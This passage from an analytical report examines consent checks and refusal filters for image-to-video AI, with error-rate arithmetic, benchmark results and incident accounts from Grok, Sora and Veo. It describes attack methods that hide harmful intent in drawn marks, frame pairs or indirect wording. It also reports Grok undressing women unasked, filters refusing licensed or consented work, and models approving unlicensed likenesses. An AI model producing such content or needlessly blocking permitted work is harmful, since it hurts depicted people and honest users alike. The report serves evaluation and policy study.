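Face matching would add few errors. Paravision's false non-match rate was below 0.08%, so it would reject fewer than 800 more genuine people. But it would do little to stop the imitations, because a good imitation has the right face. If the 10,000 impostors all resembled their victims and showed their own faces instead, Paravision's matcher would be expected to accept at most one. Most of the risk therefore lies in the liveness check, and a provider that advertises only its face-matching accuracy omits the more important figure, which is the liveness check's error rate.

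Even 170 impostors per million is far better than a tick box achieves. All 10,000 would have ticked it.

Real results could be worse than this. A consent check may have to match a face to a party snapshot, which is harder than matching it to a document photo. Attackers will also prefer the imitations that work best, and Identy's perfect score may not hold against a new kind. Some may feed the software an artificial video instead of showing anything to the camera, which requires separate defences. A genuine user who fails because of bad lighting can try again by a window, but an impostor can also retry, so the provider should limit failures per photo as well as per account.

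False rejections affect some users more than others. The Department of Homeland Security found higher error rates among older users on some active systems, according to Paravision, which sells a passive one. In an earlier round of government tests, only 5% of more than 3,000 combinations of systems verified at least 90% of legitimate users, as Biometric Update's *Remote selfie verification challenges raise questions about US fraud reduction plans* reported.

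### People who can't take part

A live check can't help with the grandfather's wedding photo, even if the whole family wants the clip. The provider could instead let the grandson verify his own identity and declare that the closest relatives agree. This would link the claim to an identified person, though it wouldn't prove consent. The bride can do the live check herself if she is alive.

Consent is harder to prove for group photos because each identifiable person has to be reachable, willing and able to pass the check. If each has a 94% chance of passing at the first attempt, as genuine users did with Identy, and the results are independent, all ten people in a family portrait will pass at the first attempt only 54% of the time. APIYI also warns that images with several faces may fail to register in the Seedance library. For a harmless family clip, a provider could verify only the people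 whom the instruction animates and keep the others still or blur them.

Gemini's adults-only rule protects children by stopping them from making a reusable copy of their face and voice, but it gives a mother no way to approve a single clip of her child with a birthday cake.

A consent check that requires an account excludes people who don't want one or who live where the service isn't offered. Gemini's avatars aren't available in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom, so the nurse in Leeds couldn't make one. HeyGen's QR code is a better model for people who don't want to join a service, because the customer sends them the code and they only have to make the recording. People who can't speak clearly or turn their heads need a different prompt or a human reviewer.

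### The recordings that consent creates

To prove that she agreed to a clip, the depicted person has to send the provider a recording that reveals more about her than the requester's photo does. It contains her voice, several angles of her face and perhaps her living room. Biometric laws may also apply once software measures her face to compare it with the photo.

A provider that needs to check only once can delete most of the data it collected for the check. In its notice, HeyGen promises people in Europe that it deletes the face measurements made for verification immediately after the comparison, typically within minutes. It keeps the measurements used to generate the avatar while the avatar is active, and destroys them within 60 days of the avatar's deletion. Google keeps the recordings in the user's account until the user deletes them or leaves them unused for three years. It doesn't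 use them to train its generative models, except to address abuse or harm. HeyGen may train on videos from non-enterprise customers who have agreed.

ByteDance can compare next year's photo of the actress with her original verification only if it has kept data from that verification. Storing that data may be worthwhile for an actress who appears in a new advertisement every month. For a single surfing clip, the provider should delete the recording and keep a note that the check succeeded.

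Verification has a large privacy advantage over a register of people who object. Someone who wants nothing to do with animated photos doesn't have to submit anything, because the provider refuses her photo by default. This works only if the provider applies the check to every way of uploading a person's picture.

### Withdrawing consent

When the owner of a Gemini avatar removes a friend's access, the friend can't make new images or videos with it, but Google leaves the existing ones in place. Deleting the avatar doesn't remove them either. The owner may also have to delete an avatar on YouTube, which stores its avatars and recordings separately from Gemini's.

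Google couldn't retrieve files from other people's phones, but it could let the owner delete the copies stored on Google's computers, as OpenAI did with characters. YouTube does something similar with remixes, which are new videos built from another user's video. If the owner of a Short (YouTube's short-video format) opts it out of video remixing after publication, YouTube deletes the existing remixes. So a large platform can trace and remove derived clips.

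One argument for Google's approach is that a friend may have spent an evening making a film with six people in it, and one of them shouldn't be able to destroy it after a quarrel. But the film shows that person doing things she never did, and she may have agreed before she knew what they were. A fair compromise would block further sharing of hosted clips as soon as she withdraws consent, and delete them after a short period in which the friend can replace her with someone else. Professional contracts need different terms, since an advertiser can't reshoot a campaign every time an actor changes his mind.

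The depicted person can't use any of these rights without knowing which clips exist. Google's avatar settings list when and where an avatar was created and which services its owner has used it in. A useful log would also include the friend's name, the instruction, the date and the clip. Without such a log, Dave can withdraw his permission only after somebody happens to show him the dance clip.

### Consent records that work across providers

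D-ID saves a valid consent recording so the user can reuse it for later avatars, and ByteDance's Group ID does much the same for Seedance. Neither helps when the requester takes the photo to another company, so the licensed actor would have to repeat the check with every provider his advertiser tries.

A portable consent record would avoid this, and some of the groundwork exists. The World Wide Web Consortium's standard for verifiable credentials lets one organisation sign a statement about a person that others can check. A 2023 technical specification from the standards body ISO, TS 27560, sets out what a record of consent to data processing should contain. Neither deals specifically with likenesses, but a record for image-to-video could combine them as follows.

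The actor would pass a live check once, perhaps at his agency. The agency would sign a record naming the advertiser, product, permitted content, audience and end date. When the advertiser uploads the actor's portrait, the provider would verify the signature, match the portrait to a reference image of him, check whether he has withdrawn consent, and compare the request with the permitted content. If he withdrew consent, every provider that checked the record would stop making new clips.

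This would let the provider check the licensed actor's permission without reading his contract. Software could enforce the dates and the advertiser's name exactly. A term such as "no undignified scenes" would still need judgement, and two providers might interpret it differently.

The withdrawal check could also create a privacy problem. If the provider asks the agency about the actor before each clip, the agency learns whenever someone uses his face. Issuers could avoid this by publishing a single list of thousands of records for providers to download and search themselves. Storing a reference image in the record would also create another biometric file to protect.

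Providers would also have to decide whose signatures to trust. They could reasonably trust a talent agency that would risk its reputation by signing false records, but not a website that signs anything for a small fee. Once records are easy to reuse across services, employers and apps may also demand broad consent from everyone who signs up, as websites do with their terms. A private person's record should therefore cover one requester and one purpose and expire within weeks, even though these limits make it less convenient.

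## When a system refuses, and how often it is wrong

Every system that screens requests makes two kinds of mistake. It may reject the licensed actor's portrait before any software checks his signed consent record, and it may pass a clip that humiliates the nurse because neither the photo nor the text looked suspicious. When abuse is rare, even a good filter can turn away far more innocent users than abusers.

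### Four ways to turn down a request

A system refuses at input when software checks the photo and text, finds a problem, and stops the request before the model generates anything. This is quick and takes little compute, but the software has to predict what the clip would show.

A refusal at output comes after the model has made the clip, so software can examine the frames and sound, but the user has waited for a clip they won't receive. For Sora 2, OpenAI used output checks to catch requests that got past the input filters. One check was a reasoning model that the company had trained specifically to apply its content policies.

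With silent alteration, the system changes what the user asked for without saying so. A user who asks for a minister staggering out of a bar might get a clip of her walking past one. Outsiders find this hard to prove, as Hoag, Modas and colleagues (2026) show with still images in *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*. In March 2026 they sent 14 image generators text requests for celebrities, fictional characters and logos. In one set of 56 requests for the actor Daniel Craig, the systems refused 7 and produced a recognisable Craig in 19. The other 30 pictures showed no recognisable celebrity. The systems may have changed his face on purpose, or developers may have removed celebrities from the training data. Some of the prompts were also vague enough to fit any rugged man with blue eyes.

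Partial compliance means the user gets some of what they asked for. A developer who asks Google's Veo for four clips may receive three. According to Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines*, a shortfall like this means a filter blocked the missing clip. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* reported that Grok sometimes returned a blurred image.

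Silent alteration is worst for honest users, because they can't tell whether the system has refused, misunderstood or failed. It also tells an attacker nearly as much about which wording to change as an open refusal would, because a user who uploaded a photo will notice at once if the face in the clip is different.

### Sora 2's error rates

The miss rate is the share of requests violating the provider's rule that the system lets through, and the false refusal rate is the share of allowed requests that it blocks. A company that publishes only one of these rates tells outsiders very little, since a system can have a miss rate of zero simply by refusing every request.

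In September 2025, OpenAI reported when Sora 2 refuses requests and how often it is wrong. Testers had written thousands of prompts designed to defeat the safeguards. OpenAI ran these prompts through a version of the model that doesn't refuse, graded the resulting clips, and measured how its output filters handled them.

| Type of content | Violating clips blocked | Allowed clips passed |
|---|---:|---:|
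| Sexual, using a likeness | 98.40% | 97.60% |
| Sexual, without a likeness | 96.04% | 96.20% |
| Self-harm | 99.70% | 94.60% |
| Violence and gore | 95.10% | 97.00% |
| Political persuasion | 95.52% | 98.67% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.82% | 99.11% |

For sexual content using someone's likeness, the miss rate was 1.6% and the false refusal rate was 2.4%. Both rates were lower than for sexual content without a likeness, perhaps because OpenAI added classifiers for videos of real people. The self-harm filter caught the most violations but also blocked the most clips that should have been allowed, as expected from a strict threshold.

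The table has no row for harmless-looking clips that the depicted person never agreed to, so the classmate's dance would count as allowed if it wasn't sexual.

### Ten million requests

Suppose a provider receives 10 million requests, about six hours of Grok Imagine's traffic in early 2026, and 1 in 1,000 is abusive. If its filter has Sora 2's error rates for sexual content using a likeness, it blocks 9,840 of the 10,000 abusive requests and misses 160. It also blocks 2.4% of the 9,990,000 benign requests, or about 240,000. Of its roughly 249,600 refusals, about 96% are mistaken.

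The share of refusals that are mistaken is f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + dp], where p is the share of requests that are abusive, d is the share of abusive requests that the filter blocks, and f is the share of legitimate requests that it blocks. The result depends heavily on p, which outsiders rarely know.

| Abusive requests | Abusive requests missed | Benign requests blocked | Share of refusals that are mistaken |
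|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 10 | 16,000 | 216,000 | 18% |
| 1 in 100 | 1,600 | 237,600 | 71% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 160 | 239,760 | 96% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 16 | 239,976 | 99.6% |

At 1 in 1,000, the filter blocks about 24 benign requests for every abusive one it stops. That ratio can still be justified, because without the filter 10,000 people might have had to deal with a fake sexual clip of themselves, while most of the 240,000 blocked users lost a holiday video and a minute of their time. It would be much harder to justify for a filter that stops silly dances.

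Treating a refusal as evidence of guilt would also be wrong. In this example, a provider that suspended accounts after one blocked request would punish 24 innocent people for each abuser. The false refusal rate would have to fall from 2.4% to about 0.1% for even half of the refusals to be correct.

### Why real rates differ from test rates

OpenAI's figures come from difficult prompts, but most real requests are easy. A benign prompt from a tester trying to break the system, such as a woman in a swimsuit on a beach, is likely to resemble a prohibited one. Ordinary users ask for dogs, landscapes and birthday cakes, which a nudity filter should seldom block. The false refusal rate in ordinary use is therefore probably well below 2.4%. But even at 0.24%, about 71% of refusals in the 1-in-1,000 example would be mistaken.

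The miss rate in real use could be higher or lower than in testing. Many abusers type exactly what they want, which makes them easier to catch than a professional tester. Others share tricks online, retry until something works, and adapt to each new filter. OpenAI also used its testers' findings to adjust its blocklists and classifier thresholds. If it then tested the filters on the same prompts, the published scores would overstate how well the filters work. The company doesn't say whether it used separate prompts.

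The figures also cover only the output stage. Suppose an input filter had already caught 90% of violating requests and wrongly blocked 1% of allowed ones. If the two filters erred independently, together they would miss only 0.16% of violations but wrongly block about 3.4% of allowed requests. In practice, a violating request that gets past one filter is more likely to get past the other, so the two would miss more than 0.16%.

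Small changes in wording can greatly affect how often a system refuses. Hoag and colleagues found that Google's Nano Banana image model refused 39% of requests that described a celebrity in about 30 words without a name, but only 4% of those that listed keywords. A test that used only one of these formats would have missed this difference.

*OVERT* (2025) tests image generators with harmless prompts chosen because they are likely to trigger a safety filter. Some are paired with a harmful version, which helps in comparing systems because a filter that blocks both prompts is reacting to the topic instead of the harm. The benchmark can't show how often filters block ordinary users' requests, which would take a random sample of real requests to measure.

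### Harmless photo, harmless text

Image-to-video systems are also difficult to test because a harmless photo and a harmless instruction can combine to produce a harmful clip. *SafeGen-Bench* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photo of two rival presidential candidates with an instruction to make them hug, which results in a clip of a reconciliation that never took place.

Their benchmark contains 392 pairs of a photo and a text in ten categories, including privacy, celebrities and politics, sexual content and misinformation. To build it, they searched collections of images and videos for suitable opening frames, had a language model write a text for each, and checked the pairs by hand. When the harm involved two people but the collections only had pictures of individuals, they cut people out of separate photos and put them on a shared background.

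Ma and colleagues tested five video models and had GPT-4o score frames from the clips for harm. The open model CogVideoX had the worst average score, 44.5, and Runway's Gen-3 Turbo had the best, 17.1. Kling 1.0, the other commercial system, scored 24.7. Both companies' filters had rejected some of the pairs.

A low score can reflect weak ability rather than good judgement. Gen-3 Turbo also had the lowest average score for following instructions, 46.9 against CogVideoX's 66.8, and scored only 25.1 in the celebrity category. When the researchers gave it a harmless request for a woman dancing on a road, it struggled to produce a coherent dance. A model that can't make two candidates hug can't be abused for that purpose, but this may change when its developer improves it. All five models are old, so the ranking is a poor guide to today's products.

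The results for separate filters should stay valid for longer. Ma and colleagues ran one filter on the texts alone and another on the photos alone, and in seven of the ten categories the filters failed about 80% of the time. The text filter caught 35% of the self-harm prompts but none of the misinformation prompts. These results support OpenAI's decision to review the photo, text and output together in the first Sora.

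### Instructions inside the picture

A requester can also put part of the instruction in the image. Video models can now follow arrows, symbols and rough sketches on a photo, and some accept a first and a last frame and generate what happens between them. These controls help animators, but they also let a user leave the harmful part of a request out of the text.

*VPA-Guard* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) introduces VVA-Bench to test this. The benchmark has 452 unsafe requests, of which 367 use marks on a single image and 85 use a pair of frames. It also has 45 safe requests that use the same kinds of marks for innocent purposes. The researchers ran the unsafe requests on four recent commercial models, first without and then with their own defence.

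The defence starts with a library of 42 known attacks, each with an explanation of how it works. For each new request, software finds the most similar attacks and adds their explanations to the prompt, along with an instruction to refuse if the image and text together imply harm. When the defence misses an attack, another model writes an explanation of it for the library.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded | With the defence | Safe requests refused with the defence |
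|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wan 2.7 | 100.0% | 50.2% | 6 of 45 |
| Kling 2.6 | 99.6% | 61.2% | 4 of 45 |
| Hailuo 2.3 | 81.2% | 44.9% | 6 of 45 |
| Veo 3.1 | 74.8% | 42.2% | 7 of 45 |

The success rates may be less alarming than they look, because they seem to count every clip that a system didn't refuse, whatever it showed. On the study's five-point scale for harm in the finished video, where 1 is safe and 5 is critical, the average was 2.1. If that average counts refusals as zero, the delivered clips averaged about 2.4, between "borderline safe" and "moderate harm". So the safest reading of Veo's 74.8% is that it refused about a quarter of the requests. The harm scores are also rough, because they came from an automatic judge whose ratings of finished videos correlated only moderately with those of human experts (0.55).

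The defence roughly halved the success rates, but it also refused 12.8% of the safe requests, a rate Sun and colleagues describe as low. At that rate, a system would refuse 1.28 million of 10 million benign requests, though it should refuse fewer in practice because most ordinary photos have no arrows drawn on them. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark is better at measuring vulnerability than false refusals, and 45 examples are too few for a precise rate.

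A smaller test of five models, including Seedance 2.0, varied how openly the text expressed the harmful aim. Attacks succeeded 31% of the time with explicit wording and 50% with indirect wording. Veo's rate rose from 7% to 23%. Filters evidently still depend a good deal on wording, even in systems whose main input is a picture.

Neither benchmark tests how systems handle consent. Sun and colleagues took most of their images from AI-generated collections, and both studies test for harmful content. A system could get a perfect score on both and still animate the classmate's photo without asking about consent.

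### Comparing companies on the same prompts

Journalists have made the most direct comparison between well-known products. In June 2026 WIRED found dozens of sexualised AI images and videos of famous women on public Grok pages, some of them photorealistic. According to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*, WIRED then tried the problematic prompts on Grok's competitors. ChatGPT, Meta AI and Claude refused. Gemini refused one request but responded to another with an image of a celebrity trapped in a giant's hand.

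The comparison shows that other companies could refuse such requests, and Grok could presumably have done the same. But it used very few prompts and tested only images, so it can't establish refusal rates for video. WIRED saw what Grok users had managed to make and publish, but had no record of how often Grok refused. Researchers who spoke to WIRED thought that Grok's newer filters had reduced the undressing of real people.

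Larger comparisons also show wide gaps between companies. In one experiment in *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026), researchers asked Google's and OpenAI's systems to alter 100 photos of real faces according to sensitive attributes such as sexual orientation. Gemini refused 2.75% of the requests and GPT refused 21.25%. GPT's refusal rate also depended on whether the requested identity included "gay" or "straight". It is hard to think of a good rule that would allow one of those words more readily than the other, whether or not a system should carry out any of these requests.

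### Complaints from Google's developer forum

Test sets give rates, but complaints better show who gets refused. Three posts on Google's developer forum closely match test requests from the start of this report.

In *Licensed celebrity likeness blocked by "prominent individuals" filter*, a developer called Xerost was building a service that would make short videos of a celebrity artist, sometimes with a fan. The artist and the artist's agency had signed a licence that covered AI video. Gemini Omni rejected the reference photo at upload because it contained "certain prominent individuals that violate Google's Responsible AI practices". Xerost asked whether any licence could get past the filter, and whom to contact. The reply suggested contacting a sales representative or trying another forum.

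The documentary company tanukifilms wanted to animate childhood photos of women who are now mothers and grandmothers. In the film, each woman's younger self would sit in an interview chair, listen to the questions and perhaps nod or look bored. The company explained in *Request allowlist access for Veo on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* that the women had supplied the photos and signed releases. Veo blocked the photos because they showed children. An age classifier estimates how old someone was when the photo was taken, but these women can consent for themselves because they are adults now.

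*Veo 3.1 image-to-video blocks wholesome commercial storyboard* describes the third developer's attempt to animate a picture of a grandfather and grandson walking along a forest path for a family advertisement. Veo refused, although Google's own image model had generated the picture, and it refused again after the developer removed every mention of people from the text. Generating the scene from text alone worked, but the characters looked different in every shot. In *Safety protocols prevent the use of children*, Michael_Epstein had the same trouble with an AI-generated ten-year-old, whom he had invented to avoid using a real child.

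These accounts all come from people who wanted the block lifted. Nobody on the forum had seen the licence or the releases, and someone who had neither could have written similar posts. But if the accounts are accurate, these refusals did not protect anyone who needed protection.

Whether these refusals count as false depends on which Google document sets the rule. The general policy on prohibited uses doesn't forbid any of these clips, but the filter's documentation forbids them unless Google has approved the project, so the software may have worked as intended. In that case, the fault is in the rule, which makes no exception for a signed release.

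Google has a reason to be careful even with the invented grandson, since a synthetic picture can still show a real boy. In *Consent as Continuing Governance*, Ren (2026) gave five AI systems a policy against using a real person's likeness without valid permission, along with an AI-generated portrait of Ren and no licence. The systems approved the portrait for an advertisement in 5 of 15 runs when a provenance record described it as AI-made, and in 8 of 15 when the record also named the requester as the file's copyright holder. They justified every approval on the grounds that an AI-made image doesn't show a real person.

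Google could avoid both mistakes with images its own models generate by recording whether the user supplied a photo of a real person. Veo could then animate a grandson invented from text, and treat one based on an uploaded photo as real.

### Google's refusal codes

When Veo refuses, the error message may include an eight-digit support code. Developers can look it up in a public table, which is more than many companies offer. Hoag and colleagues found that the image services they tested identified such refusals only as "content moderation", so they couldn't tell which safeguard had acted. The most relevant of Google's categories are these:

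| Category | Codes | What Google rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Child | 58061214, 17301594 | Depictions of children, unless the developer has selected the setting for all ages and Google has put the project on its allowlist |
| Celebrity | 29310472, 15236754 | Photorealistic depictions of a prominent person, unless the project is on the allowlist |
| Sexual | 90789179, 43188360 | Sexual or suggestive content |
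| Third-party content | 35561574, 35561575 | Content covered by safeguards for third parties' material |
| Other | 74803281, 29578790, 42876398 | Miscellaneous safety problems |

The codes show why the system refused the request from the developer with the forest path. The developer had selected the setting for all ages, but the project also needed Google's approval. The photo produced code 17301594 and the text produced 58061214, so Google seems to use different codes for the two inputs. The message about the text mentioned only "sensitive words", but the code showed that the filter had classified the request as involving a child.

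Some refusals depend on where the user is. Google's adults-only limit for Veo 3 and 3.1 in the EU and the UK also applies in Switzerland, the Middle East and North Africa, according to a reply to matstops in *VEO 3.1 safety reasons explanation*. If this limit blocks a developer in Leeds from making a video of a birthday party, rewording the prompt won't help.

The licensed artist's refusal came without a code. The table also has no category for a private person who hasn't agreed, which fits Google's rules for ordinary uploads.

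### What a refusal message should contain

A refused user needs to know whether the problem is in the photo, the text or the finished clip, which rule applies, and whether they can fix it. For the documentary company, a useful message would be: "This photo seems to show a child. If you are this person and are now an adult, you can verify your identity here." Someone who asks for a sexual clip of a colleague should get a plain refusal that doesn't suggest different wording might work.

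Providers have a fair reason to be vague about how they detect abuse, because an attacker who learns which word or part of the picture set off the filter can change it and try again. Explaining that permission is missing doesn't carry the same risk. Telling the nurse's former boyfriend that she must complete a live check doesn't help him get past it, because he can't complete it for her. Providers can therefore explain refusals based on consent more openly than those based on content.

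Ren's experiment suggests that software can distinguish requests that call for verification from those it should refuse, though some systems rarely do so. In the main test, all five systems approved all 60 requests with a valid licence and none of the 300 without one. They differed when the licence was missing or the requester only claimed that the person had agreed. The expected response was to ask for verification, which ChatGPT did in 23 of 24 runs, Claude in 12, Gemini in 7, Qwen in 6 and Kimi in 5. In the remaining runs, they blocked the request. Both responses protect the person depicted, but a block leaves an honest requester no way to proceed.

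The test used one person's likeness and collected decisions rather than videos, so it is weak evidence of how a whole video service would perform. Ren also gave the systems a tidy licence record, but an ordinary upload has no step for submitting one. Xerost's problem was that its filter acted before anyone could submit the licence. When a system refuses to animate a famous face, it should let the user submit proof of permission and have a person review it if software can't.

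The message should also state whether the user has to pay. A refusal at output comes after the provider has generated the clip, and *Veo 3.1 Fast* found no clear answer in Google's documentation on whether Google charges for it. Charging for refused clips would discourage people from retrying abusive requests. It would also charge every honest user whose clip the filter wrongly refuses, and in the earlier example these users outnumber the abusers by 24 to one.

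## Documented failures and their causes

Filter accuracy wasn't the main problem in most of the best-documented failures of 2025 and 2026, although even a provider with sensible rules and a well-tested filter will let some bad requests through. xAI released a setting that undressed people when nobody had asked for nudity, and OpenAI launched a video app before deciding who could object on behalf of dead people. Some of these cases involve still pictures or clips made from text, but they are relevant to animated photos because the same companies wrote the rules and built the checks for both.

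### Grok Imagine's "spicy" setting

xAI's policy had banned depicting a person's likeness "in a pornographic manner" since January 2025. In early August that year the company released Grok Imagine, which turned a still picture into a clip under one of four settings: normal, fun, custom and spicy. A few days earlier an xAI employee had posted that the spicy setting "can do nudity", according to Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI’s “Grok Imagine* (2025), a letter to US authorities that 14 other groups also signed.

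The system did have some controls. Ars Technica's *Grok generates fake Taylor Swift nudes without being asked* (2025) reported that direct requests for nude pictures of Swift produced blank boxes and that the spicy setting refused to sexualise children. Users also had to enter a date of birth. When the groups behind the letter tested the product on 11 August, xAI didn't offer the spicy setting for photos that users had uploaded.

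Jess Weatherbed, a reporter at The Verge, found the failure the first time she used the product, within about a day of its release. She asked for pictures of Taylor Swift celebrating at the Coachella festival and got more than 30 stills. She then chose the "spicy" setting for one, and it produced a clip of Swift taking off her dress. "I in no way asked it to remove her clothing," Weatherbed said in BBC News' *Elon Musk's AI accused of making explicit AI Taylor Swift videos*. The setting undressed Swift in several clips but not all. The BBC couldn't verify the results, but reporters at another site got similar clips of other famous women, along with some that the system blurred or blocked.

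xAI announced no correction. It hadn't commented when the first reports appeared, and Musk spent that day encouraging users to share what they had made. On 7 August the company opened Grok Imagine to everyone for free. Four days later, the Consumer Federation of America and its co-signatories found that the spicy setting still made nude videos from pictures that Grok had generated.

Clare McGlynn, a law professor at Durham University, told the BBC that this was misogyny "by design". The evidence supports part of that charge. xAI designed the setting to produce nudity, but it also blocked direct requests for nude videos of Swift, which it would hardly have done if it had wanted them. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) reproduces a January 2026 post in which Musk wrote that Grok was supposed to allow upper-body nudity of "imaginary adult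 humans (not real ones)".

Following that rule requires the software to distinguish real people from imaginary ones. xAI seems to have relied on the picture's source, treating uploads as possibly real and generated pictures as invented. That approach would also miss a neighbour whose photo a user had first run through an image generator. In Swift's case the mistake was easy to avoid, because the user had typed her name one step earlier and the system only had to carry it forward to the animation step.

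### The undressing of women and children through Grok

By late 2025, people could use Grok's image tools by tagging the @Grok account in a public thread on X, where everyone could see the result. The Grok tab inside X and the standalone Grok app and website also offered these tools, but kept results private unless the user shared a link.

The written rules banned pornographic likenesses and the sexualisation of children. xAI also had filters on requests and outputs, and lists of known child abuse images. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigated under the country's private-sector privacy law and found that neither xAI nor X Corp., which runs X, had any process for finding out whether a depicted person had agreed (*Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA*, 2026).

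Both companies had assessed the privacy risks before the crisis, but badly. X Corp. had assessed an older image model and didn't update the document for Grok Imagine until March 2026. xAI rated the occasional sexualised deepfake a "low" risk and hadn't considered that large numbers of users might make them. It also saw no need to assess the @Grok account separately, because it thought the account only gave people another way to reach existing services. The Commissioner disagreed, because @Grok published its results as it made them. Users of the standalone app had to share theirs in a separate step.

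On 23 and 24 December 2025, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including pictures that other people had posted. Within days, users were removing clothes from photos of women and children. By one estimate, they made about three million sexualised images in eleven days. The press and the women in the pictures raised the alarm, and the companies say they learned of the problem on 28 December. Many victims said X hadn't answered their reports (Nolan, 2026, *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*).

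The correction came in stages. The dates below are the ones the companies gave the Commissioner.

| Date | Change | Days since 28 December | What remained open |
|---|---|---:|---|
| 28 December | Staff began searching for violating content and removing it | 0 | All three routes |
| 8 January | @Grok stopped making sexualised images of identifiable people, and only paying users could generate images through it | 11 | The Grok tab and the standalone app |
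| 14 January | xAI extended the block on sexualised images to the other two routes | 17 | The standalone app, according to reporters |

The limit to paying users was the first change the public heard about. The British government called it "insulting" to victims because it turned the making of unlawful images into a premium service. The argument for the limit was that X could identify paying users more easily. Henry Ajder, a deepfake expert, replied that people can give false details and use temporary payment methods, and that identifying offenders afterwards doesn't prevent the image from being made. Ashley St. Clair, who later sued xAI, said that many of the accounts targeting her were already verified. The limit must have reduced the volume of images, since it shut out most users, but it gave xAI no information about the woman in the photo.

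On 14 January X also announced its limit on revealing clothing and its regional block. The regional block applied to "the Grok account and in Grok in X", according to the statement quoted in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026). The quoted statement doesn't mention the standalone app. Gizmodo described layers of limited restrictions that differed depending on how users reached Grok, and PBS reported the same week that the standalone app was still generating explicit images.

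xAI told the Canadian regulator that it had protected the standalone app on 14 January as well. Both accounts could be true if the company had installed a filter that didn't work very well. Engadget later found that Grok would still undress men, which suggests that xAI had built the fix around the victims in the news. The written policy protected men just as much.

#### What the companies replied

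X first responded officially on 3 January, with the warning to users. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) noted that the response contained no apology for what Grok could do. Journalists who wrote to xAI got the automated reply "Legacy Media Lies".

The companies told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that users "bear primary responsibility for the content that they generate" and that people used the tools for personal and artistic purposes. They added that they had never intended Grok to make sexualised deepfakes and were taking all reasonable steps to prevent it. The Commissioner accepted that users supplied the photos and instructions, but held the companies accountable because they had built the tool, hosted it and offered it commercially.

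X Corp. reported that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. The Commissioner asked what number had been halved. xAI gave no figures for the standalone app and had no reliable way to count the harmful images made there.

The findings also address the objection that a huge public service can't check consent for every photo. The Commissioner agreed that this might be impractical, but reasoned that the companies had chosen to build the service that way and so should have made sure Grok refused sexualised images altogether. Any provider should follow the same reasoning and refuse to make an intimate picture if it can't find out whether the person shown agreed to it.

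In June 2026 the Commissioner found the complaint justified and considered it still unresolved because the companies hadn't shown that their new safeguards worked. The companies refused a recommendation to suspend Grok Imagine until they could show this, but agreed to yearly outside audits and quarterly reports.

xAI has kept to the view that users are at fault. In July it sued a man who had made sexualised images of adults and children with Grok, according to Moon (2026), in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*. Virginia and Oregon sued the companies in November, and Virginia's attorney general alleged that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature", a claim that no court has yet tested (OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026) has the details). X's safety team answered the same day that users had deliberately got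 around the safeguards and that the company had since tightened them, Popular AI reported.

### Sexual deepfakes on Grok.com in June 2026

By the summer, xAI's stated policy was clear. In April, after an NBC report, X's safety team had said that it prohibited users from "generating nonconsensual explicit deepfakes" and from using its tools to undress real people. xAI had also strengthened its filters, and it told the Canadian regulator that it had begun searching social media for material that broke its rules.

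In June, WIRED found sexualised images and videos of women, including a member of the US Congress, on public Grok.com pages. IBTimes UK reported that neither xAI nor X replied to questions about the material, but that it disappeared from the site soon afterwards. Nobody outside the company can say how long it had been there, because Grok.com hides creation dates. Some of the links had appeared on X only days before.

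The filters had missed these clips when users made them, and any provider's filters will miss some. It is harder to excuse xAI for then hosting the clips at public addresses on its own website. A provider can check published clips overnight with a slower, more careful model, whereas a check during generation has to finish in seconds. There are also far fewer published clips to check, since Grok keeps most results private.

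WIRED also found a Grok Imagine video on X of Ashley St. Clair dancing in a bikini, months after she sued xAI. The company could have offered to block her face, and her lawyers could have supplied a reference photo.

In May, SpaceX warned investors that Grok's more permissive modes carried "heightened risks", including nonconsensual imagery, so it is hard to see the June clips as a surprise.

### Martin Luther King Jr. and Bryan Cranston in Sora

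At launch, Sora 2 blocked depictions of public figures without a cameo, but this rule protected only living people. Users could still depict historical figures, which OpenAI defended on free speech grounds.

Bernice King drew public attention to user-made clips of her father, Martin Luther King Jr., which she called "demeaning, disjointed". By 17 October OpenAI had paused depictions of him, and in a joint statement with the King estate it acknowledged that some of the clips were disrespectful. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2*, pointed out that OpenAI had offered to block other figures on request without making clear how it would tell a public figure from a historical one, or whether every family would have to apply separately.

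On paper, Sora's consent scheme kept living celebrities out unless they opted in by recording a cameo. Dead celebrities could neither record one nor refuse, and anyone could use their likenesses until a relative complained. The boxer Jake Paul's case shows how the scheme was meant to work. He had agreed to the use of his likeness, strangers made clips of him causing a scene on an aeroplane, and he reportedly reposted a clip of himself having a meltdown in a Starbucks.

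OpenAI's free-speech argument deserves some weight, because a block on King's likeness also stops a history teacher who wants a labelled clip of him at a march. Bernice King answered that many of the clips "never rose to the level of free speech. They were foolishness". A narrower rule could have blocked only demeaning clips, but software would have had to judge which ones those were. A block requested by the family is much easier to enforce, and it was a sensible first correction.

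Requiring families to write to OpenAI to opt out works less well for people without estates. King's daughter runs a well-known institution and has a large audience. The bus driver in the 1957 wedding photo has a grandson and perhaps a widow, and neither would think of writing to OpenAI before anything had happened. Sora's block on photorealistic uploads protected him at the time.

OpenAI's rule protected living people who hadn't opted in, including Bryan Cranston, the star of *Breaking Bad*. Some clips from Sora's invitation-only launch used his likeness and voice anyway, and Cranston took this to the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA. On 20 October, twenty days after the launch, he, the union, OpenAI and the big talent agencies issued a joint statement. In it, OpenAI expressed regret for the clips, called them unintentional and announced stronger guardrails, but didn't explain which check had failed.

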